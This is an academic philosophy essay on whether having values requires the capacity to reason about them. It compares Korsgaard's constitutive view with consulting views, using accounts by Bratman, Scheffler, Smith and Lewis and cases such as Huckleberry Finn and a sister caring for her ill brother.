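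Step 4 raises a problem that Korsgaard finds in Kant. Until a person has a principle, she has no basis for choosing one principle over another. Kant answers that the only constraint on a free will is that it act on principles it could will as laws. Korsgaard accepts this but points out that very different principles meet this constraint. Someone could make it her law to follow the desire of the moment, to serve her own interests over her whole life, or to act only as all rational beings could agree to act. In step 5, how she thinks of herself determines which of these laws she adopts.

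Most people have a jumble of practical identities, such as being a woman, a Catholic, a psychiatrist and somebody's friend. When the woman who looks after her epileptic brother tells a puzzled colleague "he's my brother", she gives the sort of answer this theory would lead us to expect. She values herself as his sister, and if she abandoned him she could no longer think of herself that way. Korsgaard finds the same idea in the phrase "I couldn't live with myself if I did that".

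### Which steps bear on values

The first two steps support the claim that reflective beings cannot avoid reasoning. Korsgaard holds that even a person who acts on every passing desire has a principle, since that person treats the desire of the moment as a reason. She therefore denies that a person could be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. On her view, Frankfurt's second addict, who never considers which of his desires he wants to win, has let his strongest desire determine what he does, and has thereby taken a position on which desire should move him.

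That is a strong conclusion to draw from an addict's indifference, and step 2 doesn't quite establish it. The step is about what a person needs *while she reflects*. The sister isn't reflecting when she catches the bus to her brother's flat, so this need doesn't yet apply to her. Korsgaard calls a mind reflective if its structure makes thoughtfulness possible, whether or not its owner is a thoughtful person. So we should read the first two steps as showing that a being with this capacity has to reason once the question of what to do comes up.

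Only step 3 could support the constitutive view, on which an attitude doesn't count as a value unless its holder can reason about it. But step 3 is about reasons, so the argument also needs the premise that valuing something involves taking it to provide reasons. Many philosophers accept some version of this premise. A more serious difficulty is that Korsgaard introduces endorsement to solve a problem that only reflective beings have. Paul, the three-year-old who worries about his hamster, can't yet stand back from his worry and ask whether to act on it. We could conclude that he has no reasons and values nothing, or that his concern doesn't need endorsement because nothing has called it into question. The first two steps don't favour either conclusion.

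The explanation in step 5 includes valuing, since a practical identity is a description under which a person already *values* herself. If every value needs endorsement, this one does too, and there seems to be a regress like the one in Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires. Korsgaard stops it by arguing that a person who reflects far enough will see that she needs practical identities because she is human, and a human being can't act without some conception of who she is. The person therefore has to value her own humanity in order to act at all.

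A defender of the consulting view would stop the regress sooner. The sister's identity as a sister may just consist in caring about her brother as she does, in which case her reasons go back to an attitude she never had to endorse. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea makes the related argument that Korsgaard can't adequately justify the critical resources people use to find their way among their practical identities, and that this leaves her torn between rigorism and voluntarism. The lawyer's case illustrates both problems. If her choice between being a faithful lawyer and being a benefactor of science is right because she makes it, it looks arbitrary. If some law of reason fixes the choice in advance, how she thinks of herself hardly matters.

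### Adopting ends that morality leaves open

Morality doesn't require most of what people value, such as playing the piano, baking bread, improving their Italian or traveling down the Amazon. Reath, in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, asks what practical reason could contribute to adopting ends like these if, as most Kantians believe, reason doesn't prescribe any of them. He wants an account on which it does more than find means and check that a person's ends are consistent.

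Reath separates two parts of the process. In the evaluative part, a person considers whether an end is worth adopting. Practical reason constrains how she does this, but it doesn't supply a list of worthwhile ends. Drawing on Thomas Hill's account of "deep deliberation", Reath suggests that she has to be able to justify the end to herself, now and later, and be satisfied on reflection with the kind of person she becomes by pursuing it. Her judgement should be reasonably stable, and she should give some weight to the value other people see in that end, though she doesn't have to answer to them for her choice.

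Suppose a man who plays the piano most evenings is wondering whether to give up his Sundays to it as well. On Reath's account, he should consider how much he feels like playing, but also whether he will reproach himself in ten years for the walks he didn't take with his friends, and whether there is something in playing well that even people with no ear for music could respect.

The other part is commitment. Reath thinks that if the man decides to take the piano seriously, he gains a reason to pursue it beyond the considerations that made it attractive. Until he rescinds the decision, he has to keep the piano on his agenda and take some effective means, such as finding a teacher. Reath doesn't go as far as Korsgaard, who has written that rational choice makes its object good. He objects that a choice can be rational only if it responds to features that already count in the object's favour.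 So on Reath's view, playing the piano was worth choosing before the man chose it, and his decision added a commitment to pursue it.

A reason that someone can cancel by changing his mind explains a familiar difference, even if it may seem hardly worth having. If the man had only been enjoying himself, he could stop playing the piano without a thought. Because he committed himself to it, he has a decision to reconsider, and if he just drifts away he has failed to do what he set out to do.

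None of this shows that a person has no values until she has reasoned about them, and Reath doesn't claim that it does. He remarks that people perhaps more commonly "fall into" their ends. Someone is drawn to an activity, and over time discovers that it has become important to her and is already one of her ends. He also describes a stage before judgement, at which a feature of an activity strikes a person as a reason in its favour that she hasn't yet assessed. A consulting theorist can say that the pianist already valued playing well when he began to think about his Sundays. His reasoning added an assessment of the value and a commitment to it.

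### Being ready to answer for oneself

Andrea Westlund proposes a condition that is easier to meet than reflective endorsement, though it is a condition on autonomy, not on having values. She requires only that a person hold herself answerable for her commitments, so that she would feel she owed a response to a legitimate challenge.

The condition is meant to deal with a case of Hill's, which Knutzen recounts in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020). A wife devotes herself entirely to her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. Nobody forces her, and she is glad and proud to serve him. Her attitudes seem to fit together well enough, and she would probably endorse them if asked, yet many people doubt that she governs herself.

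Westlund thinks a deferential wife's autonomy depends on how deep her deference goes. If a friend asks why she never sees her own family and she takes up the question, even clumsily, she is autonomous despite her deference. She isn't autonomous if she treats every such question as meant for her husband. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, adds that such a wife may be perfectly capable of examining objections and constructing arguments but not expect herself to do so.

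The condition therefore requires more than the capacity to reason, because a person can have that capacity and not think that anyone is entitled to call on it. It otherwise requires little. The answerable person doesn't have to defend her commitments successfully, and Westlund thinks she needs some humility about whether she could. She also doesn't need to have faced any challenge. Someone raised where nobody questions the local values may be "answerable but unchallenged", and Westlund denies that a value fails to be autonomous just because its holder has never questioned it. The sister probably meets the condition, because although she found her colleague's question odd, she took it as hers to answer and had the beginning of an answer.

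John Christman objects that the deferential wife really lacks the ability to sift properly through her reasons. If so, Westlund's condition would add nothing to an ordinary requirement of competence. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person can have this ability, as we have just seen. Paul Benson objects that there must be some standard for which challenges are legitimate, and that people reasonably disagree about what that standard should be. Westlund accepts that her account implies such a standard, but she leaves its content open to the same exchange of reasons as everything else.

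James Rocha worries that the condition counts too many people as autonomous. Oppression can warp someone's values without her noticing, and it seems strange to call her autonomous merely because she would discuss those values. Westlund replies that if she holds herself answerable for them, they no longer control her, because she can review them. This seems too optimistic if oppression also shaped the standards she would use in that review. Westlund has a better answer to Rocha's character Bigsby, who cannot imagine that his self-denigrating values might be mistaken. Bigsby can defend his values with plenty of arguments, but he evidently isn't answerable for them, because he trusts those arguments so completely that no objection could sway him.

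Even if Westlund is right that the deferential wife doesn't autonomously hold the value of serving her husband, the wife still seems to hold it, much as the brainwashed Beth values philosophy.

### The Mafioso's code

G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, objected with the example of a Mafioso. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, and doesn't think that he should keep a promise because it is a promise, or relieve suffering because it is suffering. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because he couldn't live with himself if he ran. He has a practical identity, and when he reflects on his murders in the light of it, he endorses them. Steps 3 to 6 therefore seem to imply that he has an obligation to commit them.

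Korsgaard replies that he hasn't reflected enough. If he went on, he would find that his code matters to him only because, as a human being, he needs some identity, and he would have to value his humanity. That doesn't yet give him a reason to spare anyone else. Korsgaard says that consistency can't force a person who values her own humanity to treat other people's reasons as reasons for her. She therefore also argues, on the model of Wittgenstein's remarks about private language, that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends her claim that he hasn't reflected enough against both Cohen and Velleman, who later made a version of the same criticism. It argues that both critics underestimate how much immoral action is due to inadequate reflection.

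The reply relies heavily on reflection. A Mafioso who has thought about his life for years, and has heard the case against it, hasn't obviously stopped reflecting too early. John Skorupski put a similar case to Reath, of a criminal who is satisfied with what crime has made of him. Reath, by contrast, thinks nothing rules this out, provided that other people can recognize something in the criminal's reasons, such as the skill or courage his crimes display. We can still condemn his ends morally, but on other grounds.

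The dispute matters less than it seems to for the question of what it takes to have values. Nobody in it denies that the Mafioso values honour; they disagree about whether his endorsement gives the code any real authority over him. He could hardly have an obligation to give up a code that wasn't his. If anything, he fits the modest constitutive view very well, because he can assess what he values and stand by it. He is a problem only for someone who says that an attitude isn't a value until it has survived *adequate* reflection, and that adequate reflection always leads to morality, since it would follow that wicked people have no wicked values.

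Cohen also thought Korsgaard tied obligation too closely to identity. In a blog post on their exchange, Downing reports Cohen's remark that some things he does and considers wrong are quite typical of him, so doing them hardly threatens his identity. Downing answers that Kantians mean a person's identity as a free and rational agent, while Cohen is talking about loyalties. But Korsgaard can't dismiss Cohen's point this way, because her own examples include belonging to a family and being someone's friend. Someone who is habitually late for his friends, for example, does wrong by his own standards but remains recognizably himself.

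### What Huckleberry Finn responds to

Whereas the Mafioso endorses what he shouldn't, Huckleberry Finn fails to endorse what he should. Huck lies to protect Jim while believing that he ought to turn him in. If reasons are impulses that survive reflection, Huck's impulse gives him no reason to protect Jim, because it did not survive his reflection.

How much this counts against Korsgaard depends on what moves Huck. Jonathan Bennett took him to be a soft-hearted boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, agrees that if such a reflex explained the lie, Huck's good deed would be an accident and he would deserve no credit for it. She reads him instead as having learned something he can't put into words. On the raft, he keeps noticing that Jim talks as he does, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. He never deliberates about this, but he begins to treat Jim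 as a friend, and is once surprised to find himself apologizing to him. His reluctance to turn Jim in comes largely from having perceived that Jim is a person like himself.

On this reading, Huck acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly doesn't credit him with even a half-conscious belief that he is doing right, since he lacks that insight. She thinks such people are common, and mentions a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. We usually think of him as a kind person who is bad at abstract thought, rather than a selfish person who keeps slipping up.

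Arpaly is explaining when people deserve praise, so reaching a conclusion about values takes a further step, though a natural one. If regard for Jim as a person guides what Huck notices, how he speaks and finally what he does, it is hard to see why we shouldn't call that regard a value merely because his reasoning opposes it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of theories that take this step, on which people's true values and cares are their own whether or not they endorse them or are even aware of them. But it also advises philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will to stop talking about real selves altogether. A defender of Korsgaard might welcome this advice, because Huck could then deserve praise without our having to decide which of his attitudes represents him.

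She might also point out that Huck endorses loyalty to friends, and condemns the lie only because he thinks Miss Watson's property rights outweigh it. So he may have a practical identity as Jim's friend, which he has endorsed but ranked too low. This explains his loyalty quite well, but not his sense that Jim is his equal. None of his explicit opinions support that sense, and according to Arpaly it is what makes his action praiseworthy.

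Philosophers also disagree about whether Huck is weak-willed. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) treats him as morally incapable of betraying Jim, which would make him like the mother in Frankfurt's example who can't hand over her child. That would change the explanation of why he doesn't follow his judgement, but he would still judge the attitude that guides him to be wrong.

The case therefore counts against the view that an attitude can be a value only if the person's own reflection has approved it. It counts much less against the modest constitutive view, because Huck can and does reason about his friendship with Jim, though with poor results. A constitutive theorist could even say that his loyalty is a value because it *would* survive reflection if he were able to doubt what everyone around him takes for granted. She would then have to say how much we may improve Huck's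 thinking before the verdict stops being his.

### Whether deliberation could ever begin

In 2012 Arpaly and Schroeder raised an objection that doesn't depend on how we read a novel. They pointed out that deliberating is itself an action people take for reasons. Suppose nobody could act for a reason without deliberating first. Before the sister could set off for her brother's flat, she would have to deliberate about whether to go. But she would be doing that for a reason too, perhaps because he sounded strange on the phone and she has to be at work early. She would therefore first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*, and so on without end, so she could never set off.

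Since people do act for reasons, some process that isn't itself a voluntary act must enable them to. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that such processes are everywhere, including within deliberation, when one thought leads to the next without the thinker having decided that it should. Deliberation is then a very useful tool for hard cases, and people use it through the same capacities they rely on when they don't deliberate.

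McAninch (2015) discusses a related requirement, which he calls the *guidance condition*, that a person who acts for a reason must reflectively recognize it as a reason. The condition is meant to ensure that she is actively involved in what she does, so that the action is attributable to her and others can hold her answerable for it. McAninch notes that some philosophers think the condition leads to the same kind of regress, because recognizing a reason seems to be another thing she would have to do for a reason.

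If valuing required a person to have exercised her reasoning, and each exercise had to rest on an earlier one, the regress would show that nobody values anything. Requiring only the capacity to reason avoids this result. Someone who speaks Portuguese doesn't have to say one sentence before she can say another. Similarly, the sister can have a single capacity to question her care for her brother, her reasons for questioning it, and so on, without having used it before she catches her bus.

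Arpaly and Schroeder think their argument also applies to theories that appeal to merely *possible* deliberation. If the sister's visit were done for a reason only because of some deliberation she might have engaged in, that deliberation would also have to count as done for a reason, which would require another possible deliberation, and so on. The visit would never be explained, even though none of this deliberation has to take place. But the regress threatens only a claim about what makes something an act done for a reason. A constitutive theorist can avoid it by letting the processes that Arpaly and Schroeder describe explain acting for reasons, and claiming only to explain what makes an attitude a value in a person who already acts for reasons.

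But by then she has given up much of Korsgaard's argument. Korsgaard thought that reflection was the source of a person's reasons, which would have explained why a being that can't reflect could have no values. If the sister responds to reasons by other means, and deliberation helps her do it better, we need a new explanation of why an attachment should become a value only for someone who can deliberate.

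## Valuing as treating something as a reason

One possible explanation is that valuing something partly consists in taking it into account when deciding what to do. The woman who looks after her epileptic brother didn't reason her way to loving him. But when she plans her week, she treats the fact that he has had several seizures as a reason for an extra visit. On this proposal, her attachment, wherever it came from, is a value because she treats facts like that as reasons.

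Michael Bratman and Samuel Scheffler both include treating something as a reason in their accounts of valuing. Michael Smith defines valuing as a belief and David Lewis defines it as a desire, but they too have to say how much thinking valuing requires.

### Bratman's policies

Bratman holds that, in a central kind of case, to value something is to have a policy of giving it weight in one's deliberation. A policy is a standing intention about how to act in recurring situations, such as the intention to stop at one glass of wine with dinner. The sister's policy would be to give her brother's needs a lot of weight whenever she decides how to spend her time.

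Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) explain in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that Bratman's proposal revises Frankfurt's. Frankfurt appealed to a desire about one's desires, whereas Bratman appeals to a higher-order intention or policy of treating a desire as providing a reason. The sister's policy should give weight to her brother's welfare, which is what she desires, rather than to the fact that she desires it. She visits because he is ill and alone, and saying that she visits because she has a desire to would misdescribe her.

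Bratman appeals to the sister's policies, whereas Watson would appeal to her judgements about what is worth doing. Bratman thinks policies help to solve problems that people face. One is underdetermination. The sister might judge that the job in the other city and her life near her brother are both worthwhile, but find no answer to which is more so. Another is self-management, as when her resentment about the job tempts her to cut a visit short. By adopting a policy, she settles how much each consideration will count when she decides.

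A policy also connects what a person does at different times. Because the sister expects to give her brother the same weight next month, she can promise him her Thursdays and turn down an evening class. She later keeps to these arrangements partly because she remembers making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that plans might represent where a person stands because, by connecting her actions in this way, they help make her more than a sequence of mental states. Suppose the wine drinker thinks, as the bottle comes round, that a second glass would be better just this once. His policy represents where he stands over many dinners, whereas this ranking covers only the present one.

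This is also how Bratman answers the regress of higher-order desires. He thinks policies represent a person because they organise her thought and action over the years, so they need no endorsement from a still higher attitude. He does borrow a version of Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction, requiring that none of her other policies of this kind challenge the policy.

Sayre-McCord and Smith object that a policy can't replace a judgement. They ask whether the sister could have her policy while believing that her brother's needs give her no reason to act. If she could, the policy looks like make-believe and doesn't single out what she stands for. If she couldn't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to thinking that his needs are reasons, which is the sort of judgement Bratman wanted to avoid.

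The second half of this dilemma needs more argument. The policy might rule out the belief that his needs are no reason without requiring the belief that they are, because the sister may have no belief on the matter. Similarly, someone who plans to swim across a lake presumably can't be certain that she will fail, but she needn't be confident that she will succeed.

### Scheffler's combination of belief, emotion and reasons

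Scheffler includes more in valuing than Bratman does. Besides treating considerations about a thing as reasons, a person must also believe that it is worthy and have emotions about it that seem to her merited. Kubala illustrates these conditions with an opera lover who believes that going to the opera is worthwhile, is ecstatic at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung*, and is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She also gives opera some priority when she plans her evenings. If her tears in the third act embarrassed her, her emotions would not seem to her merited, and she would fail that condition.

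The sister meets every condition except, perhaps, the one about belief. Whether she meets that one depends on how the belief relates to emotions such as her alarm when her brother doesn't answer the phone. Scheffler favours the view that the belief helps explain why the emotion seems merited, so she would need to hold the belief already. Kubala mentions an alternative, that the belief partly consists in the emotion's seeming merited. In that case she may not need any separate thought about her brother's worth.

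One could also drop the belief and treat the other conditions as symptoms of valuing. Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes valuing as an attitude towards an object that grounds stable dispositions to feel, act, deliberate and pay attention. On this view, the sister includes her brother in her plans *because* she values him. Treating his needs as reasons is then a result of valuing him, which reverses the proposal we started with. To defend that proposal, one would have to show that she couldn't have the attitude without the deliberation it normally leads to. If a stroke left her able to love her brother but not to plan anything, it isn't obvious that she would have stopped valuing him.

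### Smith on what a rational person would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that to value an act is to believe that one would desire it if one were fully rational. Kubala credits Lewis with the objection that philosophers who equate valuing something with believing it valuable are arguing in a circle unless they can say what that belief consists in. Smith can explain it as a belief about what one would want in improved conditions. To value looking after her brother, the sister would have to believe that she would still want to do it if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly.

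Most beliefs don't move anyone to act, so Smith has to explain why this one should. In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), he contrasts it with beliefs about etiquette. A man may recognise the norm that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person, but not embrace it. Smith thinks that this gap can't arise when people judge their options desirable in the course of deciding what to do. If the sister could conclude that visiting was the most desirable option and coherently add "so what?", she would need something further to move her to go. A desire to do whatever is desirable wouldn't help unless her deliberation led to it, and we would then have to explain how it did.

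Smith allows that tiredness, despair or illness can break the connection between judgement and desire. In his view, a person who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it or is to that extent irrational. So during a bad depression the sister could still value her brother while having no wish to see him.

Smith and Bratman disagree about what deliberation produces. Wallace and Kiesewetter distinguish a narrow conception of practical reasoning, on which it ends in beliefs about what one ought to do, from a broader one, on which it can end directly in an intention. Smith's account of valuing fits the narrow conception, and Bratman's the broader one. When the sister's judgements leave her torn between two good lives, Bratman can say she still has something to settle by reasoning.

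A discussion in the symposium suggests that, on Smith's view, the sister needn't believe the absurd claim that reason itself requires people to love her brother. Philippa Foot had observed that the people who defended Leningrad during the siege didn't worry that only their love of the city held them together, and she asked why people couldn't care about justice in the same way. Smith replies that the citizens could have listed what they loved about Leningrad and then admitted that they loved it rather than Berlin because they had grown up there. They couldn't sensibly have disapproved of a Berliner for loving Berlin. People do disapprove of someone who cares nothing for justice, and Smith thinks this makes sense only if that person has missed reasons that would count with any rational creature.

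The sister's love is more like the love of Leningrad. She doesn't think strangers are mistaken not to love her brother. So the belief Smith requires of her can only be about herself, namely that clear thinking would not remove the attachment her upbringing gave her. This is easier to believe of her, though she has probably never thought it either.

In 1996 Holton offered a counterexample to the definition: the Muggletonians, a religious sect who held that the path of Reason leads to evil. A Muggletonian believed that if he became fully rational, he would turn into Satan and blaspheme against God. Smith's definition therefore implies that he valued blasphemy, which is plainly false. John Bigelow and Smith replied that Holton had understood the position too rationalistically. They have a point if being fully rational means only that one's desires have survived experience, information and reflection,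 because the Muggletonian could expect his love of God to survive all three. But if Smith means so little by "rational", his definition tells us less about what the sister must believe.

Smith has since rejected the purely cognitive account. He and Sayre-McCord (2014) argue that someone who believes a thing is good but has no desire for it doesn't value it, so valuing requires both the belief and the desire. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) also withdraws the answer he gave in *The Moral Problem* to whether we can use reasoning to criticise what people want for its own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Strandberg reports that Smith explained reasons in terms of rationality, while many philosophers now explain rationality in terms of responding to reasons. If they are right, believing that one would want something if one were rational comes close to believing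 that one has a reason to want it, and Smith's account begins to resemble the others.

### Lewis on desiring to desire

Lewis thought that valuing something is desiring to desire it. On this view, an addict who wants heroin but wishes he didn't does not value it, and the sister values her brother's welfare if she wants to want it. She has probably never put it to herself that way, but if she were appalled by the offer of a pill that would make her indifferent to him and let her sleep at night, that would be good evidence that she does want to want it.

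Lewis doesn't require the sister to believe that she has reasons, or that her brother is worth caring about. He mentions ideal conditions only when explaining what makes something a value. According to his *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), a reprint of his part of the symposium, a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. The sister's own conditions needn't be ideal for her to value something. If she wants to want something that nobody would value in ideal conditions, she values it even though it isn't a value.

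Although the account uses Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires, Frankfurt denied that the hierarchy could explain valuing. Scheffler also distinguishes valuing something from wanting to want it. Sayre-McCord and Smith explain what they think the hierarchy leaves out by imagining someone who wants something and wants that desire to be effective, but expects that one or both desires would not stand up to rational scrutiny. They don't find it credible that she values what she wants.

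Another difficulty is that people can be more or less sure that something matters, and can also think that it matters more or less. For example, a woman may be certain that punctuality matters slightly, but only half convinced that prayer matters, while thinking that if it does, it matters enormously. A single desire doesn't seem to have enough structure to capture both. Smith considers treating her certainty as the strength of her second-order desire, and how much she thinks something matters as the strength of the first-order desire she wants to have. The woman would then have a weak desire to want very much to pray. But someone with no doubts about prayer might have the same weak desire because she finds piety tiresome.

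### Where the accounts disagree about the sister

The sister, as she is, probably values her brother on all these accounts, provided that they don't require her to have formulated the relevant policy, belief or desire. The accounts differ on whether she values him if we change her state of mind. In one variation, she is depressed, feels nothing for her brother and doesn't want to visit him. She wishes she did, and believes she would if she were thinking clearly. In the other, she visits gladly and would hate to stop caring, but she has decided that her devotion is worthless and that she would lose it if she thought clearly.

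| Account | The depressed sister | The sister who thinks her devotion worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Values him if she still means to give his needs weight | Values him if her policy can survive her opinion of it |
| Scheffler | Values him only if she is still disposed to the emotions | Doesn't value him |
| Smith (1994) | Values him, though her lack of motivation is irrational | Doesn't value him |
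| Sayre-McCord and Smith | Doesn't value him unless some desire remains | Doesn't value him |
| Lewis | Values him | Values him |

Most people would probably say that the depressed sister still values her brother, at least if she recovers. Smith's original definition and Lewis's imply this directly, and Scheffler can reach the same conclusion by saying that the illness temporarily hides her dispositions. The other variation is harder to judge. It resembles the case of Rafael, who keeps following football despite thinking it worthless, except that the sister expects her desires to fail scrutiny while Rafael sees nothing wrong with his. She values her brother if the test is what she will grieve over, but not if it is what she would defend.

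### Responding to a reason and taking something to be one

When her brother sounds confused on the phone, the sister rings his doctor. Saying that she treats his confusion as a reason could mean either that she reliably *responds* to it by doing something about it, or that she *takes* it to count in favour of ringing.

The first reading must require more than a reliable response. A man who blushes whenever his manager comes in responds reliably to her presence, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to blush. The sister acts intentionally, and what she does depends on her other information. If her brother said he had just woken up, she would wait ten minutes and try him again. If the first reading requires both of these features, it is defensible, and someone could satisfy it with no idea of what a reason is, as Paul, the three-year-old who makes his grandmother promise to check on his hamster,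 probably does.

The second reading requires that the sister could get it wrong by her own standards. She can wonder whether mild confusion late at night is really a reason to disturb the doctor, decide that it isn't, and discount it next time. She doesn't need the word "reason" for this, but she has to be able to question how a fact bears on what she should do, which is already a small piece of reasoning about what matters and how much.

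Theories of autonomy differ in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require a person's motives to respond to a wide enough range of actual reasons, while others require only that she can evaluate her motives, which she can do even if she is wrong about what she has reason to do.

On the first reading, Scheffler's condition about reasons adds little to the emotional pattern that Jaworska calls caring. If believing that something is worthy also consists in finding one's emotions merited, and a child can find his worry merited just by not objecting to it, then all of Scheffler's conditions are compatible with the consulting view, on which a person has her values first and can use reasoning to serve them. On the second reading, a person values something only if she can ask what a consideration counts in favor of, which is close to the constitutive view.

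Bratman's policies concern deliberation, so someone who never deliberated could hardly have one, unless we stretch "policy" to cover any settled pattern of response. But a person may reason from her policy every day and be unable to reason about it. If the sister had been raised in a strict sect, for example, she might weigh her brother's needs against everything else with great skill but be unable even to consider whether they should weigh so much. She would still seem to have the policy. The constitutive view requires that she be able to assess the value itself, so it would have to deny that having the policy is enough for having the value.

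Lewis's definition doesn't mention reasons, so it favours the consulting view on either reading, although the sister must be able to have desires about her own desires. Smith's favours the constitutive view, because a creature that merely responded well to reasons would have no beliefs about its fully rational self. Smith and Sayre-McCord use both readings. They say that Huckleberry Finn acts freely when he protects Jim, because he responds to the evidence of their common humanity. But they think that valuing requires believing that what one wants is good, and that autonomy requires acting on such values.

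Their argument for putting valuing on the more demanding side has the same gap as their argument against Bratman. They describe a woman who thinks her desires would fail rational scrutiny, and she plausibly doesn't value what she desires. But it doesn't follow that to value something, a person must believe her desire for it would pass. Paul has no opinion about whether his worry would survive scrutiny, so the example doesn't apply to him.

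Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter either. People say that a hiker treats a bridge as unsafe when she tests each plank, and also when she unthinkingly keeps to the path that avoids it. Which reading we need depends on what we want an account of valuing to explain. If we want to explain why the sister's evenings, moods and plans all revolve around one person, it is enough that she responds to his needs. But to explain why she thinks she would be *wrong* to become indifferent to him, or why people argue about what to value, we have to suppose that she can take things to be reasons. Bratman and Scheffler want to explain some of each, which may be why their accounts are hard to classify.

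### How much thought this asks of people

All these accounts can seem too intellectual. Few people have adopted a policy about their deliberations, and fewer have considered what they would want if they were fully rational. Sayre-McCord and Smith make this objection to the accounts that use higher-order attitudes. They hold that a person can value things without any attitude towards her own beliefs and desires, although most people acquire such attitudes in time. Kubala extends the objection to the belief that Sayre-McCord and Smith keep in their own account. He describes being attached to a trashy television show. He would be upset if the network cancelled it, and being upset would seem fitting to him, yet he can't name anything good about the show. It isn't just a way to relax, because other shows would probably relax him more and he doesn't care about them.

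The usual reply is that the policy or belief may be tacit. People have policies they have never put into words, such as not discussing money with friends, and we discover these policies from what they consistently leave out of consideration. Kubala examines several ways the belief could be tacit. It might be like the belief that the moon is not made of cheese, which most people have never thought about but which follows from other things they believe. That doesn't fit the television show example, because nothing else the man believes implies that the show is good. The belief might be something he has absorbed without noticing, like an implicit bias. Or he might have no belief yet, only a readiness to form one.

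Kubala answers, as he does about Rafael, that only the person's emotions and motives could be evidence of the tacit belief, and he concludes that they are more basic than the belief. This is a good argument against adding the belief merely to save a definition. The reply also makes these accounts harder to use in defending the constitutive view. If a tacit belief or policy is only a pattern in how a person feels and acts, then treating something as a reason is only responding to it, and small children can do that.

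To avoid this, she would need evidence of tacit thinking that goes beyond the pattern. The sister's reply to her puzzled colleague provides some. She says "he's my brother", which she evidently thinks is reason enough. She doesn't take the question to be about what causes her behaviour, as the blushing man might. Her answer suggests that she already took their relationship to be a reason before anyone asked, though she may have begun to do so only when she had to reply.

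## Whether reasoning about ends finds values or makes them

The consulting view implies that what a person values is settled before she starts to reason. The woman who looks after her epileptic brother fits this well. When she tells a colleague "he's my brother", she seems to report something that has been true of her since childhood. But people also think about whether to change careers or take up the cello, and it is less clear that the aims they end up with were there before they started.

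The word "value" can mean the worth of a thing or someone's attitude of valuing it, and people might find or make either one. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a dispute about worth, in which realists hold that facts about what we have reason to do exist before we deliberate, while Kantian constructivists hold that agents construct these facts through their own willing. The consulting view is about the attitude. A realist who thinks that music was always worth loving can still say that a student who comes to love it has gained a value.

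Reasoning *reveals* a value if a person already held it and could have been mistaken about it. It *makes* a value if she didn't hold it before and holds it now because she reasoned. It makes a value more *definite* if what she already valued ruled out some answers but left several open, and she settled on one of them by reasoning.

### Hume's limit on reason

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason can't set anyone's ends. He thought we use reason to find out what is true or false. A desire doesn't represent the world as being any way, so it can't be false, and nothing we discover by reasoning can contradict it. Hume allowed that a desire can rest on a mistake, as when someone wants a thing that doesn't exist or chooses means that won't work. But he thought a man who makes no such mistake isn't unreasonable if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have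 his finger scratched.

Wallace and Kiesewetter illustrate the contrast he relied on. If someone believes they have done their shopping and learns that they haven't, they should give up the belief. But if they intend to go shopping on Wednesday, learning that they haven't gone yet is no reason to give up the intention.

Hume's argument encourages *instrumentalism*, the view that all reasons for acting concern means to ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reports Candace Vogler's observation that this is the default view in contemporary philosophy, despite the many refutations. Instrumentalism suits the consulting view because it implies that a person's ends come from somewhere other than reasoning. But a person can look for means to an end only if the end is definite enough for her to tell what would achieve it.

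### Ends too vague to act on

Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins drew attention to ends that are too vague for means-end reasoning. Wiggins's *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980) starts from Aristotle's claim that people deliberate about what is "toward the end". Something can be toward an end by causing it, as a cloak causes warmth, or by being part of it, as good conversation is part of an enjoyable evening. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle thought that discovering and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem, and a task for practical wisdom.

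Suppose a man has wanted to be a good father since his daughter was born six years ago. That aim rules out hitting her or forgetting her birthday, but it doesn't settle how he should spend an ordinary Tuesday. Then his firm gives him a client in California, and he spends most evenings on the phone until eight. The extra pay would let the family move somewhere with a garden. He can't simply weigh fatherhood against work, because earning the money also seems to be part of being a good father.

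He first asks whether providing for her would be enough. He remembers how much it bothered him to hear about her first lost tooth from the childminder, and how he has always felt sorry for a colleague who sends expensive presents to children he hardly knows. He concludes that a good father knows his daughter from day to day. He already had this end, and it had shaped his feelings for years. If he had said last month that money was enough, he would have been wrong about himself.

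Next he asks when he should see her. Breakfast is rushed and his wife needs the car on Saturdays, but he could move some of the calls to after dinner, so he decides to be home for dinner. It is much harder to say that he already valued being home for dinner. His concern to know her ruled out seeing her only in the holidays, but reading to her at bedtime would have satisfied it just as well if the calls had been at different times. Even if someone who knew him well could have predicted that he would choose dinner, that wouldn't show he already valued it, just as a doctor's prediction that he will catch a cold next week wouldn't show he has one now. At this step, his reasoning made an existing value more definite.

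He then tells his daughter that he will be home by half past six, four nights a week. A year later he misses the dinners when he travels, even though she would happily eat with the neighbours. Being home for dinner now matters to him in its own right. He didn't infer this new value from anything. It grew out of a year of dinners, and his reasoning contributed by leading him to be home for them.

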